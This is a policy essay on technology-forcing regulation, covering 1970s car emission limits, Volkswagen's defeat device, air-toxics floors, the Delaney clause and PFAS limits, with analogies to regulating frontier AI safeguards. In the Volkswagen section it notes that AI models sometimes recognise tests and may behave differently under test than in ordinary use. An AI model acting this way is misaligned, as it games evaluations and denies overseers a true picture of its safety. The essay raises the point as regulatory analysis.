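Five companies applied for a delay in the spring of 1972. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles, 384 run by vehicle makers and 116 by makers of control devices. One car met the limits for both pollutants, and none had been driven 50,000 miles. EPA head William Ruckelshaus still refused the delay in May, saying the companies had not shown that the technology would be unavailable.

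His staff had based this on a prediction. They multiplied each car's emissions after 4,000 miles by a factor for wear to estimate emissions at 50,000 miles. They then adjusted for lead in the fuel, for the difference between a prototype and a factory-built car, and for replacing the catalyst once. None of General Motors' test cars had the type of catalytic converter that the EPA thought best, so the staff started from the company's cars with no converter and calculated how they would perform with one made by a supplier, Engelhard. The National Academy of Sciences was more cautious. It had found that the technology was not yet available, though the larger carmakers might succeed under certain conditions, such as cleaner fuel and replaceable catalysts.

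Four of the companies sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA. Judge Leventhal accepted that the agency could rely on a forecast of progress, but held that each step needed a reasoned basis. He then compared the two mistakes the EPA could make. If it granted an unnecessary delay, new cars would be dirtier for a year. The Academy expected this to have a small effect, since 1974 cars would emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. If the EPA wrongly refused a delay, it might disrupt an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. Strict limits could also increase pollution for a while if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones.

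An EPA official argued that a wrong refusal was the safer mistake, because the agency could relax the limits later. Leventhal replied that a late relaxation would penalise the company that had done most to comply. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If Ford equipped its factories for the strict limits and the EPA then relaxed them to suit General Motors, Ford would be left selling cars that cost more and drove worse. A company that expects this has a reason not to get ahead of its rivals. An AI developer that built expensive safeguards for a deadline its rivals missed could face the same problem.

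By April 1973 the technical evidence was much better. Six cars from one General Motors test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, and three still met the limits. Ruckelshaus judged that models making up 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass. Yet this time he granted the delay, and the level of certainty required of him affected that decision more than the new evidence did. The court had asked for a high degree of confidence before a refusal, and he feared that factories that had never mass-produced catalysts would struggle to make more than ten million in their first year.

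### From one state to the whole country

Ruckelshaus set interim limits for the country as a whole at roughly half the 1974 limits, a level he thought most models could reach without a catalyst. For California, which bought about a tenth of new cars, he set limits of 0.9 grams of hydrocarbons and 9 grams of carbon monoxide, which he expected would require a catalyst on every car. Manufacturers would gain experience with catalysts there, and any production failure would affect only part of the market.

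Almost all carmakers adopted the oxidation catalyst for 1975. It burns off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in the exhaust. Lead ruins it, so the rule also depended on a supply of unleaded petrol. The three-way catalyst, which spread between 1979 and 1981, removes nitrogen oxides as well. It works only if the mixture of air and fuel stays within a narrow range, so it needed electronic engine controls.

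The EPA suspended the nitrogen oxide limit in July 1973. After the oil embargo that autumn, the *Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) postponed the limits again. A rule that forces a new technology can also create new risks to measure. In March 1975 the EPA granted another year's delay because its researchers had found that catalysts produced small amounts of sulphuric acid. *Engineering the Environment* (Lee, 2013) describes a dispute within the agency over whether the acid endangered health. The official in charge of vehicle emissions later said it had never been a real problem.

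In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. The EPA then let about a third of 1981 and 1982 petrol cars emit up to 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The original limits took effect about 5 years late for hydrocarbons, 6 for carbon monoxide and 18 for nitrogen oxides. Even so, cars on the road today are 99 percent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made everyone's air cleaner* (2026).

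Chen and colleagues find that government forecasts of the cost of emission controls were usually too low and industry forecasts too high, with the industry generally further off. Estimates of the actual cost of the controls on a 1981 car range from about $875 to $1,350 in 2002 prices.

### Did the law cause the inventions?

Carmakers might have developed catalysts without the law. To test the law's influence, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, studied 2,098 successful US patent applications for emission controls, filed by firms between 1970 and 1998. They measured strictness by the estimated cost of the control equipment on each car. They then tested whether higher costs went with more patents in each of seven periods, controlling for the overall number of car patents. Some tests also controlled for lasting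 differences among the 15 firms with the most patents.

Lee and colleagues found a positive and statistically significant link in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress passed its two most demanding laws on car emissions. The link was stronger in the earlier period and held for both carmakers and their suppliers. Patenting fell from the mid-1970s, as the deadlines slipped, and stayed below 50 applications a year until the late 1980s. The delays may have reduced the incentive to invent, although Lee and colleagues suggest that firms may already have developed the three-way catalyst by then.

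The regression is weaker evidence than its significance levels suggest. Its measure of strictness relies on the cost of equipment, which depends partly on what firms have already invented. The study also assumes that this cost did not change between 1970 and 1972, so the measure hardly varied in the years with the strongest result. The study has no comparison group of firms unaffected by the American rules. The rise and fall in patenting fits the history of the law, but the study can't establish how much of it the law caused.

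### Why airbags took longer

The same carmakers faced another technology-forcing rule at almost the same time. In 1970 the federal car safety agency required "passive" protection, which works without any action by the passenger, for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats by July 1974. In practice this meant airbags. This rule too set an outcome, requiring that a dummy come through a frontal crash at 30 miles per hour without specified injuries. But airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years.

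Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute the difference to politics and procedure and reject cost and complexity as explanations. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, summarise an earlier version of the argument. The EPA needed Congress to delay its deadlines, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own, so carmakers found the safety agency easier to fight.

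Lee, Hounshell and Veloso object that this treats each technology as a black box. Carmakers had introduced airbags by 1973 and catalysts by 1975, but the two may not have been equally ready for mass production, which depended on close work between carmakers and suppliers. Early airbags also had a design fault that made them dangerous to children and smaller adults, and requiring airbags sooner might have put that fault in more cars. This is another reason to hesitate before blaming the delay on procedure alone. Two cases cannot show how much procedure mattered, but they suggest that a deadline is weaker when the agency enforcing it can also move it.

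### What made forcing work

The car limits benefited from a repeatable test. In 1972 the companies used different fuels and procedures, and EPA staff had to convert the results using calculations that Ruckelshaus admitted were imprecise. But the official procedure gave everyone a common standard for the next round. Once a car had run 50,000 miles and passed, it was hard to argue that the limits were impossible to meet.

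Suppliers outside the car companies also provided evidence. The law required the EPA to test any control system submitted to it and publish the results, so a catalyst maker could show that the limits were achievable even if every carmaker denied it. In 1973 two suppliers warned of production problems, which favoured the carmakers, and Ruckelshaus gave the warnings weight because the suppliers would lose sales if the limits were delayed.

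A 1969 settlement with the government barred carmakers from sharing their research on emission controls. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that nobody knew how far the technology had come until the EPA held hearings and made its own assessments.

Suppliers of AI safeguards would find it harder to play this role. A catalyst maker could buy a car and fit its device, but a company that sells misuse filters or monitoring tools would need a developer's permission to install them in a closed frontier model, or would have to test them on a weaker model that anyone can download. To produce the same kind of independent evidence, a law would have to give suppliers access to closed frontier models.

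The threatened penalty was $10,000 a car, which for ten million cars could in theory have reached $100 billion. Leventhal thought the EPA would never use its power to shut down the industry. Some companies also seem to have taken the threat more seriously than others. Chrysler spent only 10 to 16 percent as much on emissions research as General Motors and Ford did. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* cites Gerard and Lave's suggestion that Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect enforcement. A moderate penalty that a regulator would impose might have influenced Chrysler more.

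The suspension clause made the threat more believable, because it gave the EPA an option between closing factories and abandoning the limits. Any suspension had a fixed length and required specific findings and strict interim limits. Congress later delayed the limits for much longer, without such conditions.

### How Volkswagen gamed a good test

A repeatable test is predictable, so a product can be designed to recognise it. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a "defeat device", software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The car ran its emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. The EPA announced in September 2015 that these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in ordinary driving. The limit was then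 0.07 grams per mile, so the worst case was about 2.8 grams, not far below the 3.5 grams emitted by a car with no controls.

Regulators had missed the gap between test and road emissions for years because the cars passed every official test. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by attaching portable instruments to a few diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The EPA then told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, without specifying those conditions in advance.

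The European Union made on-road tests compulsory for new models from September 2017. At first it let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to give carmakers time to adapt. It later cut this to 1.43 times the limit, with the extra 0.43 allowing for error in the portable instruments, and then to 1.1 as the instruments improved. The laboratory limit stayed the same while the allowance for error shrank, which is one way for a duty to tighten as measurement matures.

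AI models also sometimes recognise tests, and a model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the developer intending it. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, wrote the software on purpose, so regulators could punish someone under a ban on defeat devices. To find out whether an AI model's safeguards work as well outside the test as in it, regulators would need evidence from ordinary use, such as samples of real requests with users' identities removed.

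### Exhaust could be measured before it could be controlled

The main difference from frontier AI is that in 1970 engineers could measure exhaust even though they could not yet control it. Congress could set a distant target because laboratories could test whether a car met it. For AI, both measurement and control are uncertain. A law that required a 90 percent cut in the risk of biological misuse would have no agreed baseline, and a developer might appear to comply by choosing an easier test.

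Leventhal's comparison of the two mistakes also depended on measurement. He could call the harm from a one-year delay modest because the Academy had estimated the delay's effect on total emissions. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a year's delay in AI safeguards. Car pollution also builds up over millions of journeys, so a late limit still prevents much of the harm, whereas an AI safeguard introduced after a catastrophe does nothing about the harm already done.

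Even for cars, Congress set limits before anyone could measure the final harm exactly. Scientists knew more about how much exhaust cars emitted than about how many illnesses each gram caused. Regulators faced that harder question more directly with toxic air pollutants under the same Act. The exhaust limits were a proxy for health, but the link between the two was plausible. In August 1970 Delbert Barth, a federal scientist, had worked backwards from proposed air quality goals and concluded that emissions needed to fall by 92 to 99 percent from 1967 levels.

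A legislature could look for similar proxies in AI. It might require a developer's security to withstand a hired team of attackers for a set time, or its filters to stop a set share of attacks the developer has not seen before. These targets could exceed what any company can achieve today, as long as assessors can already repeat the test and get nearly the same result. If they cannot, a stricter target would mostly force companies to get better at the test.

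## Toxic air pollutants, where the best available controls came first and risk limits later

The Clean Air Amendments of 1970 also covered factory pollutants that cause cancer or other serious illness, but Congress set no percentage cut for these. Section 112 told the EPA to list each such pollutant and limit emissions to a level with "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", so the agency had to judge how much harm a given level of emissions would do. By 1990 it had listed eight pollutants and finished limits for seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). Congress then reversed the order, requiring plants to match the best controls already in use in their industry before the EPA assessed the remaining risk.

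### No known safe dose

Nearly every pollutant that the EPA listed or planned to list causes cancer, and the agency assumed that no amount of such a substance is completely safe. Taken literally, an "ample margin of safety" therefore meant zero emissions. The EPA concluded in 1979 that zero emissions would end steelmaking, oil refining and electricity from coal, among other things.

The agency tried to get around this problem when it regulated vinyl chloride, a gas that factories turn into plastic. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Bork, 1987), the court opinion that later reviewed the case, recounts that in 1976 the EPA required plants to cut emissions by about 95 percent, the most that the best available technology could deliver. The EPA had estimated that uncontrolled plants caused between less than one and twenty cancers a year among the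 4.6 million people living around them. The limit would therefore leave at most about one cancer a year, but the agency never said whether that was safe.

The Environmental Defense Fund sued, arguing that the EPA could consider only health. The EPA settled by proposing a stricter limit, with zero emissions as the eventual goal, and then took no final action for more than seven years. In 1985 it withdrew the proposal, citing unreasonable costs and the lack of any proven better technology.

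The law also gave the agency a reason to keep its list short, because listing a pollutant started a fixed timetable for limiting it, even if the science wasn't ready. In a later opinion from the same court, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Silberman (2008) blamed the slow progress on unrealistic time frames and scientific uncertainty.

### Deciding what is safe before counting the cost

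The Natural Resources Defense Council challenged the withdrawal and argued for zero emissions. The court rejected both sides' readings of the law. Judge Bork wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so the EPA did not have to ban every carcinogen. But the court also found that the agency had based its decision on technology instead of health. The agency's lawyer had told the judges that if a pollutant caused known harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA could set the limit at 99 when the cost of going lower far outweighed the benefit.

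The court required two steps. The EPA must first decide what risk is acceptable on health grounds alone, ignoring cost and feasibility. It may then set a lower limit to allow for what scientists don't know, and in this step it may consider cost and technology. Bork thought this margin especially important where scientists estimate the effect of low doses by drawing a straight line down from high ones. Such a line shows some risk at every dose "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge".

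EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), a rule on benzene, set numbers for both steps. In the first step, the agency estimates the added lifetime cancer risk for a hypothetical person who breathes the air at the most polluted spot near a plant, 24 hours a day for 70 years. It usually treats that risk as acceptable if it is no more than about 1 in 10,000. In the second step, it tries to bring the risk down to 1 in a million or less for as many people as possible, taking cost and feasibility into account.

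The EPA had considered and rejected making one number decisive, such as a risk of 1 in 10,000 or one cancer case a year. A limit on individual risk alone could miss a pollutant that gives ten million people a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. Each person's risk would be a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 benchmark, but the pollutant would cause about 100 cancers over 70 years. A risk of 1 in 2,000 for ten people would exceed the benchmark but probably cause no cancers. The agency also warned that it could set exact goals but could not estimate risks with comparable confidence. It would give more weight to an estimate for a known human carcinogen than to the same figure based on limited animal tests.

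The benchmarks led the EPA to different decisions for different sources. The highest individual risk from plants making ethylbenzene and styrene was 2 in 100,000, and the plants were expected to cause about one case of cancer every 300 years. More controls would have cost $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1 percent, so the EPA didn't require them. For benzene storage tanks, where the highest individual risk might have been as much as 4 in 10,000, it required controls that would reduce that risk to 3 in 100,000.

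### The four steps of the 1990 law

Congress kept the benzene approach but moved it to the second stage of a new process.

1. Congress itself listed 189 pollutants, so the EPA no longer had to establish that each one was hazardous before acting. The agency can change the list, but since 1990 it has removed only four substances and added one.
2. The EPA sorts plants into industry categories and sets limits for each. For large emitters, meaning those that could release at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several, the limits cannot be looser than a floor. The floor for new plants is the level achieved by the best-controlled similar plant. For existing plants it is the average of the best-performing 12 percent, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants.
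3. Within eight years, the EPA reviews the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the required controls in place. It must set stricter limits if the existing ones do not provide an ample margin of safety. The Act requires this review only once.
4. At least every eight years, the EPA reviews the technology and revises the limits "as necessary" to reflect new practices and controls.

Smaller emitters usually face looser limits based on generally available controls, with no floor and no required risk review.

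Suppose an industry has 50 existing plants, and the cleanest 12 percent, six plants, emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. Their average is 4 grams, so the limit for existing plants can be no looser than 4. A plant that emits 20 grams must cut its emissions per tonne by at least 80 percent, and the plants that emit 5 and 7 grams must also improve. New plants must emit no more than 2 grams. If the industry had only 25 plants, with the same six cleanest, the limit for existing plants could be no looser than the average of the best five, which is 3.4 grams.

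The EPA cannot consider cost when it calculates the floor, but it can when it decides whether to go further. It also doesn't need to know how many people the pollutant harms or to forecast what engineers will invent, as the 1970 car limits required. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, a study of the air toxics rules, describes the aim as raising all plants to the level of the best performers without forcing them to adopt unproven technology.

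Moore, a former Senate lawyer, objected in *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* that Congress had abandoned the principle of 1970 and let the supposed limits of technology hold back the protection of health. Moore was criticising the amendments as a whole, but the objection applies to a floor whenever even the cleanest plants in an industry are dangerous. Congress left those cases to the residual risk review.

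### What the reviews changed

By 2022 the EPA had issued limits for almost all of the 169 industry categories that needed them, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022). That is far more than seven pollutants in twenty years, but the limits came late. *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence* (Yeatman, 2013), written for a think tank that campaigns against much federal regulation, reported that the agency had issued none of its air toxics standards on time.

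By December 2023, the EPA had also completed the risk review for about 104 of 115 categories of large emitters, according to an agency official in NACAA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Program Update* (2023). In 2008, the EPA added no controls for eight industries after finding cancer risks below 1 in a million, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *EPA Elects Not to Amend Four Air Toxics Rules* (2008). Other reviews had large effects. Based on its technology review, the agency prohibited mercury emissions from existing plants that make chlorine with mercury cells, according to the Environmental Law Reporter.

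Counting amended rules would overstate how often limits became stricter. The EPA's 2020 amendments to its rule for engine test facilities, for example, dealt with startup, shutdown and malfunction periods and with electronic reporting, according to the Environmental Law Reporter.

The biggest legal fight over the reviews concerned 238 facilities that make or use synthetic organic chemicals. In 2006 the EPA estimated that none posed a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000, though two were exactly at that level, and it readopted the existing limits. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, arguing that the Act required the EPA to bring the risk down to 1 in a million. Judge Silberman ruled that the Act requires a formal rulemaking when the risk exceeds 1 in a million but does not dictate the result. He called the wording a "deliberately ambiguous compromise".

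The court also held that a technology review does not require the EPA to recalculate the floor. In the example of 50 plants, the limit could stay at 4 grams even if the six cleanest later got their average down to 1. The floor is based on the best performers at the time it is set and does not automatically tighten as they improve. The measurement behind the decision was also weak, because the EPA relied on a questionnaire that the industry's trade association had collected, but the court let the result stand.

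It is harder to establish how much these rules reduced emissions than to count how many the EPA wrote. Forecasts are easy to find. In 1989, for instance, the agency expected its benzene rules to cut emissions by 20,000 tons within two years (Los Angeles Times, 1989). But *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* points out that few researchers have compared such forecasts with what happened. Researchers often lack data on individual plants and struggle to work out what the plants would have emitted without the rule.

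### Deadlines that needed lawsuits

In November 2021, reviews were overdue for 93 of the 169 categories, and 42 of them were at least five years late. The EPA had not started on 65. It had completed 55 risk reviews since 2015, 54 of them under a court order or a consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce).

The workload helps explain this. To review 169 categories every eight years, the EPA would have to finish about 21 reviews a year. The inspector general reported that a combined review of risk and technology takes 34 to 74 months. In fiscal year 2021 the agency had the equivalent of 51.5 full-time staff for this and related work, and had never calculated how many it would need. Its budget for the work was about $3.6 million, down from $6.7 million the year before.

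Without the right to sue, the deadlines would probably have achieved much less. But lawsuits also determined which industries the EPA reviewed first. The agency ranked industries by cancer risk and other measures of harm only when it had staff to spare after dealing with court orders and political priorities.

### When the risk estimate itself changed

The EPA issued new risk values for chloroprene in 2010 and for ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, in 2016. Both values reflected newer evidence that the chemicals are potent carcinogens. If a chemical turns out to be ten times as potent as scientists thought, a plant with unchanged emissions might see its estimated risk rise from 5 in 100,000 to 5 in 10,000, well above the EPA's benchmark.

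The new values did not tighten any limits by themselves. The Act requires only one risk review for each category and doesn't say whether the EPA may do another. By 2021 the agency had not done new reviews for most of the industries that emit the two chemicals. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2021) recommended new reviews and a process for starting them promptly whenever risk information changes.

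In 2023 the EPA proposed stricter rules after it voluntarily repeated risk reviews for the first time. It found the risk unacceptable for the synthetic organic chemical industry, whose limits it had left unchanged in 2006. The final rule appeared in May 2024, according to the table in EPA's *Risk and Technology Review of the National Emissions Standards*. Better measurement led to a stricter duty, but only after about eight years and an inspector general's report. A legislature could shorten the delay by requiring a new review whenever the regulator's own risk estimate changes by more than a set factor.

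### Exemptions and repeals in 2025 and 2026

Several of the stricter 2024 rules did not last. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from a standard for two years at a time, after finding that the technology to meet it is not available and that the exemption serves national security. In 2025 President Trump used this power to give coal-fired power stations, chemical plants and sterilisation companies more time to comply with the 2024 rules.

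The EPA went further for power stations. In February 2026 it repealed 2024 amendments that had tightened the limits on mercury from plants that burn lignite and on particles from coal plants, which are measured as a proxy for toxic metals. In its own analysis, the EPA predicted that the repeal would save the industry hundreds of millions of dollars, leave retail electricity prices unchanged, and increase emissions of mercury and other heavy metals. The Senate declined to take up a resolution against the repeal. In March 2026 the EPA proposed a new rule for sterilisers.

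Congress used the Congressional Review Act to revoke the 2024 rule for tyre factories. The Act bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation, so this loosening is hard to reverse.

In June 2025, Congress used the same procedure to repeal a ratchet known as "once in, always in". Under a 1995 policy, a plant subject to the strict limits for large emitters remained subject to them even if its emissions later fell below the threshold. The EPA dropped the policy in 2018 and brought back a version in 2024 for seven persistent pollutants. Without the ratchet, a plant that had cut its emissions of one pollutant from 40 tons a year to 2 could leave the strict regime and might then let those emissions rise to just under the 10-ton threshold. Supporters of the repeal said it would give plants a reason to cut emissions, since falling below the threshold would free them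 from the stricter rules.

The original floors are harder to weaken than the later improvements, because the EPA cannot set a limit less strict than the floor unless Congress changes the Act. An agency that chose to tighten a limit beyond the floor can usually reverse that decision if it gives reasons.

### A floor for a handful of AI developers

An AI law could copy the floor by requiring every frontier developer to match the safeguards of the most careful ones. The regulator would not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But the small number of developers makes this difficult. Suppose there are five, and independent testers find that the share of new attacks getting past their misuse filters is 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. The "best five" are the whole industry, so the floor is the average of all five, 76 ÷ 5 = 15.2 percent. Three of the five already do better than that and would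 not have to improve.

Basing the floor on the single best developer, as the Act does for new plants, would set it at 1 percent. But the law would then hold every developer to one company's result, which might depend on something its rivals cannot copy.

To set a floor, a regulator also needs results it can compare. Grams per tonne mean much the same at every plant in an industry, but the share of attacks that a filter stops depends on which attacks the testers try. Some practices are easier to compare, such as how many employees can copy a model's files or how soon a developer reports an incident. A regulator could start with these and set a separate floor for each. It would then have to check that the combination works, because there may be no developer that has shown it can meet all the floors at once.

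Having few companies in an industry also affects their incentives. One plant's choices hardly change the floor in an industry of several hundred plants, but each of five AI developers would know that its own improvements could become binding on all five. A leader might welcome this as a burden on its rivals, but the companies might also hold back improvements together, as the Justice Department accused the carmakers of doing in the 1960s.

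If all the leading developers have inadequate safeguards, the floor will be inadequate too. The EPA can model how much of a pollutant reaches a plant's neighbours and calculate an upper bound on their risk. AI assessors have no comparable method for most catastrophic harms, so a residual risk review with a fixed date could fall due before anyone could carry it out. Eight years between technology reviews would also be far too long, because a leading cybersecurity benchmark went from useful to nearly saturated in under a year.

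The benzene benchmarks may be easier to apply to AI, because the EPA designed them for use with poor risk estimates. A regulator could presume that a model is acceptable if its estimated risk is below a stated level, but still refuse it if the evidence is weak or assessors' estimates differ tenfold, as they have for ransomware.

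## Food and drinking water limits tied to what laboratories can detect

The EPA's benzene benchmarks specify the cancer risk it would usually accept, but in 1958 Congress had banned any food additive that causes cancer, however small the dose. Under the Delaney clause, named after Representative James Delaney, an additive cannot count as safe if scientists find that it causes cancer when people or animals eat it, or in other appropriate tests. Congress was partly responding to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food, according to *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a Ninth Circuit opinion that enforced the ban.

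Congress chose a ban because nobody could say what dose was safe. Arthur Flemming, then the health secretary, told a House committee in 1960 that scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer but had no reliable basis for choosing a safe amount. He promised to ask Congress for the power to set permitted levels once science provided a basis, but set no date for checking whether it had. The D.C. Circuit quoted the promise in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), another opinion on the clause.

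*Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) defends this division of labour, in which scientists decide whether a substance causes cancer and elected representatives decide whether to accept the risk. The FDA's record gives this view some support. To draw up its first list of ingredients generally recognised as safe, the agency surveyed 900 scientists. Only 350 replied, and 194 endorsed the whole list. The FDA dismissed some scientists' complaints about particular substances, including the sweetener cyclamate, and later had to act against those substances.

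### How an unchanged law became stricter

In 1958 scientists assessed ingredients in parts per thousand or parts per million. They can now work in parts per trillion, according to the Center for Research on Ingredient Safety at Michigan State University. If a food contains 1 part per billion of a carcinogen, a laboratory with a detection limit of 1 part per million would not detect it, while the amount would be a thousand times the detection limit of a laboratory that can measure 1 part per trillion.

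The ban depends on whether a substance causes cancer, but chemical analysis often determines whether the substance counts as being in the food. This matters for chemicals that seep out of packaging, impurities in colourings, and traces of animal drugs in meat. Laboratories were also testing more chemicals on animals, so the list of known carcinogens grew. In its *Review of S. 1442* (1981), GAO, the congressional auditor, urged Congress to re-examine the clause, citing better detection, uncertainty about low doses and the inflexibility of the law. Most of the experts GAO interviewed wanted a change but disagreed on what it should be.

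### Deciding how hard to look

Congress had already made one exception explicitly tied to detection in 1962, when it let farmers give animals a carcinogenic drug if an FDA-approved test found no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. Representative Leonor Sullivan objected that new tests often reveal residues that older ones miss, and that removing treated chickens from sale a few years earlier had cost $10 million. Manufacturers worried, by contrast, that the government would pursue a "never-ending search" for more sensitive tests and keep withdrawing its approvals.

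No test can prove that a residue is completely absent. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (Cooper 1985), by a former FDA chief counsel, explains that the agency therefore had to decide how sensitive a test must be. From 1973 the FDA developed what became known as the sensitivity-of-method rule. The agency proposed that a test must detect any residue that, on cautious assumptions, would give a person a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million.

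The agency first calculates the concentration in the whole diet that carries no significant risk, then works out how much each food may contain. Suppose that concentration is 1 part per billion, and meat, the only source, makes up a quarter of the diet. Meat could then contain 4 parts per billion, and the manufacturer would have to supply a test that reliably detects that amount.

The rule conflicted with the statute, which said "no residue", not "no significant risk". In *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the FDA could refuse a drug if no test was sensitive enough, and that it did not have to adopt a finer test whenever one appeared. But if an approved test found any residue, the agency could not call the result "no residue", however small the risk.

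In the example, meat with 2 parts per billion would be legal if the approved test detected nothing below 4, and illegal if the test could detect 1, even though the risk to the person eating it would be the same. An agency that wanted to allow harmless traces would have a reason to approve the less sensitive test.

### No exception for trivial risks

The FDA also tried to allow small risks under other parts of the law. In 1977 it moved to ban a plastic drinks bottle that might release a probable carcinogen. A test sensitive to 10 parts per billion found none in the drink, but the agency calculated that some must be entering it. In 1979 Judge Leventhal, who had also written the car exhaust opinion, held that the FDA could ignore amounts that clearly posed no danger. In 1980 the agency approved a hair dye containing lead acetate, although lead causes cancer in animals. A study had found that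 each use added half a microgram of lead to the 35 or more normally in a person's blood. Cooper describes the hair dye decision as a shift from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether it is safe.

The courts stopped this shift when the FDA extended it to substances that the clause plainly covered. In 1986 the agency approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, which had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel put the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit agreed that these risks were trivial, but ruled "with some reluctance" that the clause had no exception for them. The same court had decided earlier that year that "safe" in the Clean Air Act did not mean free of risk, but the Delaney clause left no room for such a judgement once a test had shown cancer.

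The judges recognised that the ban might make people less safe, because the law did not demand zero risk from substances that were toxic in ways other than causing cancer. A manufacturer that could not use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer might switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other toxic harm.

The EPA had allowed the pesticides benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin in processed foods before there was evidence that they caused cancer. It listed all four as carcinogens in 1988 but kept the approvals, calling the risk negligible. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit overturned that decision in *Les v. Reilly* and said that only Congress could change the rule.

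The rule tracked risk poorly. It allowed a carcinogenic pesticide in processed food only up to the level permitted in the raw crop. A weak carcinogen that became more concentrated when grapes dried into raisins could be illegal, while a stronger one that did not concentrate stayed legal. According to GAO, EPA policy also required the agency to cancel a pesticide's permitted level on a raw crop if it could not be given one for the processed food.

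### The 1996 replacement for pesticides

Congress replaced this part of the law in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which the House passed by 417 votes to 0. Turner explains that the Act took pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive, so the Delaney clause no longer applied to them. The Act set the same standard for raw and processed foods, a "reasonable certainty of no harm". The accompanying committee report equated this with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. The Act also required an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children.

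It is hard to say whether the duty became stricter overall. One campaign group complained that 35 pesticides facing a ban would stay in use. But for raw crops, the old law had let the EPA weigh a cancer risk against the benefits to the food supply, and some consumer advocates considered the new standard tougher. Turner doubts that regulators can accurately measure a risk of 1 in a million. The new standard depends on such estimates, while the old ban required only a positive cancer test.

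The change came 36 years after Flemming's promise, and only after a court had made the existing rule unworkable for the EPA. It covered only pesticides, so the clause still applied to other food additives, colourings and animal drugs.

### Drinking water rules that change form

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, as amended, the EPA sets a numerical limit for a contaminant where measuring it is feasible. Where measurement isn't feasible, for technical or economic reasons, the agency may instead require a treatment technique, a prescriptive rule about how to clean the water. For example, a utility that cannot routinely count the viruses in its water can still filter and disinfect it.

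Schuett and colleagues' plan for AI has no such test. An AI law could require particular security measures or filters until a regulator finds that independent teams can measure the result these safeguards are meant to achieve. The law would then set a limit on that result. The regulator could still delay the change by insisting that measurement was not ready.

The Act limits such delay by requiring the EPA to review every standard at least once every six years and revise it where appropriate, whereas the residual risk review for toxic air pollutants happens only once. The Act also has an anti-backsliding clause, which requires each revision to "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Effort to Pull Back PFAS Limits Spurs Statutory Tug of War*).

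The clause protects people's health rather than a specific limit, so a higher limit might in principle comply if better evidence showed it protected people equally well.

### The PFAS limits

PFAS are a large family of durable man-made chemicals, often called "forever chemicals". In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits on six of them in drinking water. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) describes the limits and the changes the agency proposed in May 2026.

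| Chemical | 2024 limit | Proposal of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA and PFOS | 4 parts per trillion each | Keep the limits, but allow some utilities until 2031 instead of 2029 |
| PFHxS, PFNA and GenX | 10 parts per trillion each | Withdraw |
| Mixtures of those three and PFBS | A combined index | Withdraw |

The EPA's drinking water limit for PFOA and PFOS, 4 parts per trillion, is the lowest level that current technology can reliably detect, according to MG+M The Law Firm's *DC Panel Puts the Brakes on EPA's Attempt to Undo PFAS MCLs*. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to choose a health goal and set the limit as close to it as is feasible. The goal for both chemicals is zero, so the limit is based on what laboratories can reliably measure rather than on a dose that scientists consider safe. A stricter limit would be hard to enforce because laboratories might disagree about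 whether a utility had broken it.

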